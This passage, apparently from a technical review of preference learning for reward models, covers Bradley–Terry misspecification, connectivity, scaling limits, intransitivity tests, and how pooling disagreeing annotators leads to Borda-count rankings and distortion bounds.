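This is the sum of a term that doesn't depend on the model and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

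ω log(ω/q) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − q)),

a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, which is zero only if q = ω. Adding up all pairs, the loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The best fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model with the lowest weighted mismatch. When the true win rates fit some Bradley–Terry model that the learner can represent, the minimum is zero and training recovers them for the compared pairs, given unlimited data.

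Because of the weighting, the "closest" model depends on which pairs the annotators saw. As in the earlier three-item example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three rates. The table shows what maximum likelihood converges to when annotators compare A with C less often than, as often as, or more often than each of the other pairs.

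| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Equal | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Ten times | 64% | 64% | 76% |

The preferences are the same in every row. More data would make the estimates more precise, but it wouldn't remove the differences between rows. A developer who changed only how pairs were sampled would get a different reward.

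Pukdee and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data. They took win rates that fit a Bradley–Terry model and altered them so that no such model fit, without changing the closest one. As the number of triplets rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases, with a typical error of 0.10 for the original data and 0.07 for the altered data. The average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points for the original data but only to 6.6 for the altered data.

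### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is right, a limited number of comparisons leaves errors in the scores. Two quantities determine how many rankings these errors spoil. The margin of a pair is the true gap between its scores. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the scores of the items that matter in use. Pukdee and colleagues define it by taking any two candidate scoring functions f and g and dividing

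- the average squared difference between their score gaps on the compared pairs, by
- the variance of f − g over the responses in the test data, within each context.

The connectivity λ is the smallest value of this ratio over all f and g. It is low if two scoring functions can agree on nearly every training pair and still disagree on test pairs. For a table of scores, λ corresponds to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, and for linear scores, to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. The definition also applies to neural networks.

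If the learner's class of functions contains the true one, the average squared error in the score gaps is at most on the order of E/λ, where E depends on how flexible the class is and shrinks as the data grow. Now pick any threshold k. A pair with a margin of at least k can be ranked wrongly only if the error in its gap is at least k, and the share of pairs with such a large error is at most the average squared error divided by k². This gives

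accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with margin at least k) − D·E/(k²λ),

where D is a constant. Suppose that D·E/λ is 0.01 and that 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5. The accuracy is then at least 0.90 − 0.04 = 86%. Doubling the connectivity raises this to 88%, but no amount of connectivity lifts it above 90% for this threshold.

In experiments with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues varied the quality of the losing responses. Connectivity and accuracy were both low when the losers were nearly always terrible or nearly always excellent. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which makes sense because λ describes the hardest pair of functions to tell apart, and the true function may not be one of them. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity helped when the true scores were far apart, but made no difference when they were close together, because the narrow margins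 then limited accuracy.

### A test on four datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. Each model was a linear layer on top of fixed features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on the test set of UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, after replacing its labels with the judgments of another reward model.

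| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues point out that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers a broader range of general instructions. This difference would explain why the two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test set, and probably why their accuracy was low. SHP had the highest connectivity but the narrowest margins. UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy because its connectivity was fairly high and its margins were the widest, so an error of the same size in a score gap reversed fewer rankings.

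The results agree with the theory, but four datasets can't establish it. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its training and test data have the same origin. The margins come from the learned rewards because the true rewards are unknown. HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly wider margins, yet its accuracy was no higher. Connectivity is still useful as a warning because a developer can calculate it for the intended use before relying on the reward model.

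### How much reward a dataset can buy

A developer wants accuracy on pairs only because it can lead to better responses. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in an experiment that optimising a policy against a learned reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* how the highest achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M.

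In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and someone picks the M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The policy may move away from the original model by a KL divergence of at most K. Its average gain over the original model is then at most

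σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no expected gain. The best of N Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. This limit applies to every method of learning from the data, whether or not the answers are noisy.

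Aouad and colleagues also proved that the limit is nearly achievable. If p√(2M) is at least 4 and the comparisons cover every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, a policy can gain at least a constant times σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}). With Bradley–Terry noise, the constant depends on how noisy the answers are. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

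The gain therefore grows very slowly with the data. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the ceiling is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. Doubling the 3.9σ ceiling would take about 8 trillion comparisons. The theorem also suggests letting K grow in proportion to log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one only adds to the risk of over-optimisation.

However, the assumption of independent rewards rules out generalising from compared responses to new ones, which is the purpose of a scoring function. If the rewards were linear in known features, a learner with accurate weights could pick out an excellent response that no one had compared, and the ceiling would not apply. The probability p is only a rough stand-in for this kind of generalisation. Experiments are needed to test whether real reward models behave as the theorem predicts.

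Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a much larger reward model that stood in for people. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used the trained model to select the best of N, with N set to the value that gave the highest true reward on average. For the smallest model and noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better than √(log M), but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the gain grows very slowly with M than that it grows as √(log M).

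## Preferences that no single scale can represent

More comparisons make fitted scores more precise, but precise scores are little use if no single scale can represent the preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A score model would need A's score to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible.

### A cycle at 70%

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If each pair is compared N times, every item wins 0.7N comparisons against one rival and 0.3N against the other, for a total of N wins. This is also the expected number under the Bradley–Terry model when all three scores are equal. Because the likelihood has a single peak, equal scores are the maximum likelihood estimate. They predict 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points. More data can't reduce this error, because equal scores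 are already the model's closest fit in KL divergence.

Three items that people like equally would get the same scores, although their comparison records would look very different. If two items are evenly matched, 100 comparisons between them will split 70–30 or more unevenly less than once in 10,000 times. The data therefore show a clear preference within each pair that the fitted scores omit.

Leaving out a pair makes the model's errors larger. If nobody compares A with C, strengths of 49 for A, 21 for B and 9 for C fit the other two results perfectly, but the model then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the fitted ranking is B, C, A, so which item comes first depends on which pairs are compared.

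### Weak and strong transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity rules out such cycles. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines it as the condition that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. The items can then be ranked, possibly with ties, so that each item beats every lower-ranked item at least half the time.

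Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts the size of the win rates. Under the same conditions, it requires

pᵢₖ ≥ max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ),

so i must beat k at least as often as i beats j and as j beats k. The table shows how the two conditions apply when A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time.

| A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | no | no | no |
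| 55% | yes | no | no |
| 70% | yes | yes | no |
| 84% | yes | yes | yes |

Any model that turns score differences into win rates through a rising curve satisfies the strong condition, because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. The Bradley–Terry model also determines A's exact win rate over C, which is 84% here.

### A clear order without a scale

Strong transitivity still doesn't guarantee that a scale exists. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel. Car 1 is also the most comfortable and car 4 the least. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise they choose by comfort, with some noise. The win rates might then be as follows:

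- Car 1 beats car 2 in 6/8 of comparisons, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5/8.
- Car 1 beats car 3 in 7/8 of comparisons, and car 2 beats car 4 every time.

On any scale, the first line means that the gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 is larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the second line contradicts this. No choice of scores or noise curve can fit these rates, even though everyone agrees on the order of the cars.

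If we reverse the comfort ranking, the cars no longer even have a consistent order. Car 4 then usually beats car 3 on comfort, and car 3 usually beats car 2 on comfort, but car 2 always beats car 4 because it goes 12 kilometres further on a litre. Each choice follows a sensible rule, but the rule compares some pairs on comfort and others on fuel economy.

Shah and colleagues proved that, for any number of items from four upwards, some strongly transitive win rates differ from those of every score model by an average squared error above a constant that doesn't depend on the number of items. They also ran simulations in which the items had a perfect order and the better item in every pair won 90% of the time. The error of Thurstone's model stayed roughly constant as they added items, while the error of a method that doesn't assume a scale kept falling.

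### What it costs to drop the scale

Without a scale, a learner has to estimate a separate win rate for every pair. If strong transitivity holds, this barely raises the number of comparisons needed. With one comparison for each pair of n items, Shah and colleagues proved that the minimax average squared error in the win rates is at least of order 1/n and at most of order log²n/n. For the Bradley–Terry model, it is of order 1/n.

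Under strong transitivity, win rates against any given opponent never rise as we move down the ranking, so the results of neighbouring items help to estimate each other. Weak transitivity only determines which item in each pair is the favourite, so one favourite may win 51% of the time and the next 99%. Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error under weak transitivity is almost as large as with no assumptions.

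The difficulty under strong transitivity is computational. The method that achieves the optimal rate looks for the best-fitting win rates under each of the n! possible orders of the items. Shah and colleagues also analysed a fast method that keeps only the strongest patterns in the matrix of results, but its error falls only as 1/√n. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright, 2018) improved the rate for efficient algorithms to n^(−3/4). *Better Algorithms for Estimating Non-Parametric Models in Crowd-Sourcing and Rank Aggregation* (Liu and Moitra, 2020) improved it further, to about n^(−5/6). For 1,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, these three rates give errors of 0.032, 0.0056 and 0.0032, compared with 0.001 for the optimal method.

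A survey by Carpentier and Verzelen (2025), *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, still lists n^(−5/6) as the best rate for an efficient algorithm. Several researchers have conjectured that no efficient algorithm can reach 1/n, but nobody has proved it. There is reason for caution, because a similar conjecture turned out to be false for a looser model, in which workers are ordered by ability but the questions they answer are not ordered by difficulty. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm that reaches the optimal rate in that model. However, that rate is slower than the optimal rate under strong transitivity, so the result doesn't settle the question there.

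The gap also closes when the better item wins every pair by some fixed margin. Shah and colleagues can then reach the optimal rate in polynomial time by first finding the order with Braverman and Mossel's sorting method. The resulting algorithm was too slow for them to include in their simulations.

### Testing the Bradley–Terry model

Noise can produce cycles in the data even when the underlying preferences aren't cyclic. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that when each pair has one result, the results fit a ranking if and only if no three items form a cycle. Kendall and Smith therefore proposed counting three-item cycles as a measure of inconsistency. But if all the items are equally good, each result is a coin flip, and two of the eight possible outcomes for three items are cycles. Fifty such items would produce about 4,900 cycles among their 19,600 triples.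 A test for cyclic preferences therefore has to determine whether the data contain more inconsistency than noise would produce.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed such a test for the Bradley–Terry model. They first estimate the strengths wᵢ from a random walk like the one in Rank Centrality. If the model is right, then for every pair

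(wᵢ + wⱼ)pᵢⱼ − wᵢ = 0.

In the 70% cycle, the walk spends a third of its time at each item, so for A against B the left side is (2/3)(0.7) − 1/3, or about 0.13. The test adds up the squares of these differences over all compared pairs and rejects the model if the sum is too large. Noise in the observed win rates would make the sum positive even if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, so Makur and Singh subtract the noise's expected contribution. This correction requires at least two comparisons per pair.

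To find out how small a mismatch any test can detect, they let ε be the typical difference between the true win rates and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry model. A test can make two mistakes: rejecting a correct model, or accepting one that is off by at least ε. The critical threshold is the smallest ε for which some test keeps the sum of the two worst-case error probabilities at or below one half. When every pair of n items meets k times and no win rate is too close to 0 or 1, the threshold is on the order of

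1/√(nk).

For 100 items and four comparisons per pair, this is 0.05, ignoring constants. Four comparisons give a single pair's win rate only to within about 25 percentage points, but the test can detect a typical mismatch of about 5 points because it combines the evidence from all 4,950 pairs.

Makur and Singh also proved that a mismatch on the order of 1/√n can make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from a ranking by average win rate. With a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the critical threshold for detecting a mismatch is of the same order, so a barely detectable mismatch can change the ranking.

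A rejection doesn't show why the model fails. If the better item in every pair wins 70% of the time, the test should reject the Bradley–Terry model even though the items are perfectly ordered. In Makur and Singh's version, "i against j" and "j against i" can also have different win rates, as when football teams play at home and away, so a home advantage alone is enough for a rejection.

### Testing transitivity

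Most tests of transitivity assume that it holds and look for evidence against it. Toyoda points out that such a test may find none because there are too few data. His test therefore assumes that weak transitivity fails, and concludes that it holds only if there is enough evidence against that assumption.

For each triple of items, the test measures how strongly the data contradict each of the two possible cycles. It takes the lowest of these values over all triples and accepts transitivity at the 5% level if that value exceeds about 4.23. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. Only the result between A and C contradicts the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the value for that cycle is 4.03, just below the threshold. With 61 wins in each pair, the value is 4.88 and the test accepts transitivity.

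The cut-off is the same for any number of items, but every triple must pass, so confirming transitivity for many items takes more comparisons per pair. The theory also requires every pair to be compared the same number of times, so it does not apply to most existing datasets.

### Are real judgments intransitive?

Reports that people choose intransitively go back at least to 1969, when the psychologist Amos Tversky attributed such choices to comparing options on several dimensions, as in the car example. Toyoda also cites studies of intransitivity in e-sports, in honey bees choosing where to forage and in gray jays hoarding food. However, in a 1997 experiment on people, quoted by Shah and colleagues, Ballinger and Wilcox found that strong transitivity usually held, although they firmly rejected every noise curve they tried.

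For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person to sacrifice to a runaway car. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, with randomly chosen letters as labels for the two items.

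Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by average win rate and measured how far each triple fell short of strong transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. They then simulated 1,000 datasets in which the win rate between two items depended only on the difference in their average win rates and rose with it, without assuming a particular shape for the curve. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, even when they analysed each prompt and presentation order separately.

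With the prompt and order fixed, the average shortfall beyond what noise would produce ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The 0.02-point shortfall is statistically significant but makes no practical difference.

Most of this evidence concerns strong transitivity, so it doesn't show how often the models' preferences were cyclic. Chawla and colleagues give one example of a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Their simulations assume every item has the same kind of noise. If a model's judgments are noisier for some items than others, as Thurstone's general law allows, they can violate strong transitivity even when the model has a clear order.

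The factual questions show that inconsistency can arise without conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B was unreliable on Denver's population, and 13.8% of the triples with Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% on average.

### Can several consistent rankings explain a cycle?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings, chosen at random, so the answers can form a cycle just as the votes of people with different rankings can. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture usually predicted the answers at least as well as a single model, and it improved most on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

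Better predictions don't prove that the rankings exist inside the model, because correlated noise could produce similar data, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. On artificial data, their method reliably recovered up to four rankings but not five, which casts doubt on some of the larger estimates, such as 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas. They also found several rankings in human answers to the dilemmas, but those data combine many people's choices, so they can't be used to tell whether any individual is inconsistent.

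A mixture of rankings also can't explain every cycle. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". In a mixture, the three corresponding win rates therefore add up to at most 200%. In our cycle they add up to 210%, so no mixture of rankings can produce it. The judge's standard must depend on which pair is being compared, as it does for the car buyers.

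### The Copeland winner and the von Neumann winner

If no scale fits, a learner can choose an item directly from the win rates. One option is the Copeland winner, the item that wins more than half its comparisons against the largest number of rivals. In the cycle where each of three items beats the next 70% of the time, every item beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three tie.

The von Neumann winner is a lottery over the items that wins at least half the time, on average, against any single item. Let a, b and c be the chances of drawing A, B and C. Against A, the lottery wins with probability

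0.5a + 0.3b + 0.7c = 0.5 + 0.2(c − b),

counting a draw of A itself as half a win. This is at least 0.5 only if c ≥ b. In the same way, the lottery holds its own against B only if a ≥ c, and against C only if b ≥ a. All three chances must therefore be equal, and the von Neumann winner picks each item one third of the time.

The methods differ more when the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, with every pair meeting equally often.

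| Method | 70% cycle | Uneven cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | three equal scores | A has the highest score |
| Copeland | three-way tie | three-way tie |
| von Neumann | one third each | A 29%, B 14%, C 57% |

A policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry score would always choose A, mainly because A beats B so often. But people prefer C to A 60% of the time. The lottery, by contrast, wins exactly half the time against each of the three items.

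The Copeland winner does not depend on how large each win is. A 51% win counts as much as a 99% win, so a small estimation error in a close pair can change the result. Ties are also common in small sets.

The von Neumann winner always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem on two-player zero-sum games, and it uses the size of the win rates. But it is a lottery, so two people who ask the same question may get different items even though the preferences haven't changed. The lottery also depends on the available options. If we remove B from the uneven cycle, C becomes the certain winner.

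Both methods need the win rates for all pairs, so they lose the main advantage of scores, which is that comparisons between some items help to predict the others. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) compromises by assuming that the matrix of win rates has approximately low rank, so a few numbers per item are enough to generate it. Two numbers per item can reproduce the 70% cycle exactly. For example, A, B and C can sit at equal distances around a circle, with the log-odds that one item beats another equal to 0.98 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The angle from each item to the next is 120 degrees, which gives log-odds of 0.85 and a win rate of 70%. Such a model can predict the win rates of pairs that nobody has compared. But an item's position on a circle is not a reward that a policy can maximise, so a developer would still need a rule such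 as the von Neumann lottery to choose a response.

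## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

Preference datasets usually combine answers from many people, and the item that wins most of their comparisons may not be the best for them on average. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 0.1 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 1.0. If everyone answers without error, A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B's average utility is higher by

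0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

More answers won't correct this, because a slight preference and a strong one lead to the same choice.

Errors help because people who hardly care make more of them, which reduces their influence. If each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing the item they prefer are β times their utility gap. With β = 1, A's supporters choose A only 52% of the time, while B's supporters choose B 73% of the time, so B wins 58% of comparisons overall. B stays ahead until β reaches about 16. Beyond that, A's lukewarm supporters choose A consistently enough for their greater number to decide the result.

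Averaging utilities across people requires a common unit, which comparisons alone can't determine. The theory has to assume one, for instance by giving everyone the same β.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the Bradley–Terry model learns from pooled answers. They proved that if all pairs appear equally often and data are unlimited, maximum likelihood orders the items by their Borda count,

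BC(a) = (1/m) Σ P(a beats b),

where the sum runs over all m items and a counts as half a win against itself. Apart from that half, this is the average win rate that Heckel and colleagues used for ranking. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

The proof uses a property of maximum likelihood scores: they make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. When all pairs appear equally often, an item with a higher score has more expected wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The proof does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true.

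Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count disagrees with both the majority and the average:

| Item | Utility for 60% of people | For 30% | For 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Sixty percent of people prefer A to B, and A's average utility is more than twice B's. Maximum likelihood still ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60%. The ranking here follows the Borda count, which depends on how many other items each person ranks below an item, so A's count would be the same if the people who prefer it to B valued it at 4 instead of 10. The result is specific to maximum likelihood. Rank Centrality gives A and B equal scores on the same win rates.

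Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified a condition under which the Borda order matches the order of average utilities. The condition is that the differences between a random person's utility for each item and that item's average utility are independent across items and have the same distribution, with some mild restrictions on its shape. The utilities in the table violate this condition because people disagree strongly about A and not at all about C.

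The Borda count gives more weight to rivals that appear more often, so the ranking depends on how pairs are sampled. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated utilities for the answer options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appears could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

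Annotators can also disagree because they were given different instructions. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both. They then used the combined data to train a model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Judging responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

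### An incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. Suppose 100 annotators each compare all three pairs of the items A, B and C. Of these annotators, 55 prefer the order A, B, C and 45 prefer B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, an average of 77.5%. B averages 72.5%, so A comes first.

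Now suppose 11 of B's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to A. A's win rate against C falls to 89% and its average win rate to 72%, which puts B first. These annotators get their favourite by lying about a comparison that doesn't involve it. To do this deliberately, they would need some idea of how the others will answer.

### How much average utility pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how bad the outcome can be when people disagree. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone answers according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

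If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The von Neumann winner, the lottery that wins at least half the time on average against any item, achieves this limit.

| β | Chance of choosing the better item when the gap is 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
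| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more accurate, for the same reason that A overtakes B in the opening example. In older theory, which assumes voters never make mistakes, even the best lottery's distortion can grow with the square root of the number of items.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short proof that the lottery reaches the limit. If one item is better than another by d, its chance of winning minus its chance of losing is 2σ(βd) − 1, where σ is the logistic function. Between d = 0 and d = 1, this curve rises ever more slowly. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/2, and above the straight line to its endpoint, which has slope t = 2σ(β) − 1. It follows that for any two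 utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ (β/2)u − tv.

Let u be a person's utility for an item drawn from the lottery, and let v be the same person's utility for the item with the highest average utility. Averaging over people and draws turns the right side into (β/2)W − tW*, where W is the lottery's average utility and W* is the best item's. The left side becomes the lottery's average margin against the best item. This margin can't be negative, so W*/W is at most β/(2t), the limit above.

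Choosing the item with the highest Bradley–Terry score is riskier. Its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the limit when β is large, and at most on the order of β². Developers usually keep the policy close to the original language model. Gölz and colleagues show that under this constraint, the distortion of the standard method can grow exponentially in β, and can even be unbounded at a fixed β if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. A version of the lottery that obeys the same constraint keeps its guarantee.

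These are worst cases, and the ratio also depends on where each person's zero lies. In the opening example, if the majority values A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1, choosing A yields an average of 0.06 instead of 0.40, a loss by a factor of 6.7. If the majority instead values A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, the gaps and the answers stay the same, but the averages become 0.60 and 0.94, and the factor falls to 1.6.

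A developer who knows something about each user can do better by giving different people different responses. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm learns from one comparison per user and adapts its lottery to the user's groups, which may overlap. With enough data, it achieves the same distortion limit within every group at once, measured against the best single lottery for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite, the group's distortion can approach 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same lottery.

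### What anonymous answers leave open

Siththaranjan and colleagues used two small populations to prove that no method can always find the item with the higher average utility from anonymous, error-free answers. Everyone values A at 0. In the first population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. B wins half its comparisons in both populations, so any method must pick the same item for both, and that item has the lower average utility in one of them.

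Even the meaning of a 50–50 split is unclear. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would produce one:

- Everyone wavers and chooses at random each time.
- Half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice.

A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise responses in the second, and ask a different question in the third. But anonymous forced choices identify only the average direction of preference, which is zero in all three cases.

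Strong assumptions can remove some of this ambiguity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, considered a population with exactly two types of people, each with its own Bradley–Terry model. They proved that with at least five items, the anonymous win rates determine both sets of scores and the share of each type, except in a set of cases with measure zero. Five is the smallest number of items that gives enough equations, with ten win rates for nine unknowns. Four items give only six win rates for seven unknowns.

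This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which allow other populations and fewer items. The theorem also assumes we know the win rates exactly, so it doesn't establish how many comparisons a learner would need. Two quite different mixtures could still produce win rates that are hard to distinguish in practice.

### Knowing who gave each answer

Shirali and colleagues divide people into types, each with its own scores for the items, and aim for the highest average score across types. They prove that with two or more types and two or more items, no method can always learn the ranking by average score from anonymous data. They then ask how much information about the annotators would be enough to learn it.

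One extra answer per person already allows a better approximation. Let Δ be the score gap between two items for a random person, and Δ̄ its average. The pooled win rate is approximately

σ(Δ̄) + ½σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ),

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training uses only the first term. In the opening example with β = 1, B's win rate of 57.7% leads it to infer an average gap of 0.31 instead of 0.34. Adding the second term makes the true gap predict a win rate of 57.8%, very close to the actual one. Shirali and colleagues show that standard estimation methods can't learn the variance from anonymous answers, but can learn it from a dataset that links two answers by the same person. The correction is still only approximate, and it becomes unreliable when people differ greatly.

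An exact method needs an answer from every type on every pair. Suppose we ask a panel with one person of each type and keep the result only if they all agree. Each person's odds of choosing B over A are e^Δ, where Δ is now that person's gap in favour of B. The odds that a unanimous panel chose B are the product of these odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the gaps, which is the average gap times the number of panellists.

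For the opening example, the panel would have three people from the majority and two from the minority. With β = 1, the log-odds are 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7, five times the average gap of 0.34, but only about 7% of such panels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons and always leads to the right policy has to ignore every panel whose members disagree.

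Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores would use all the answers, but it would take more training and memory and require knowing each annotator's type.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-panel method by fine-tuning a language model on comparisons with simulated answers from three types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The reward model matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with standard training on anonymous answers. The method also needed more answers, because the three types answered each pair repeatedly until they agreed.

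### Asking the same person again

A firm disagreement between people differs from wavering in that each person gives the same answer twice. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement as the variance, across people, of the average answer each would give if asked many times, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. It equals twice the difference between

- how often two different people disagree, and
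- how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer.

On a question that splits 50–50, two random people disagree half the time. If people contradict themselves only 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. Asking each person the same question twice is therefore enough to identify it. An option to abstain identifies the share of responses that are neither A nor B. A learner needs both repeated answers and abstentions to tell the three populations apart.

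To classify a single question correctly with 95% probability when both quantities are at least 0.1 from the chosen cut-offs, the bounds of Saravanan and colleagues require about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with the option to abstain. These numbers are probably much too high. In simulations with a slightly wider margin, 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other kinds gave reliable classifications. The researchers have not tested the method on real annotators.

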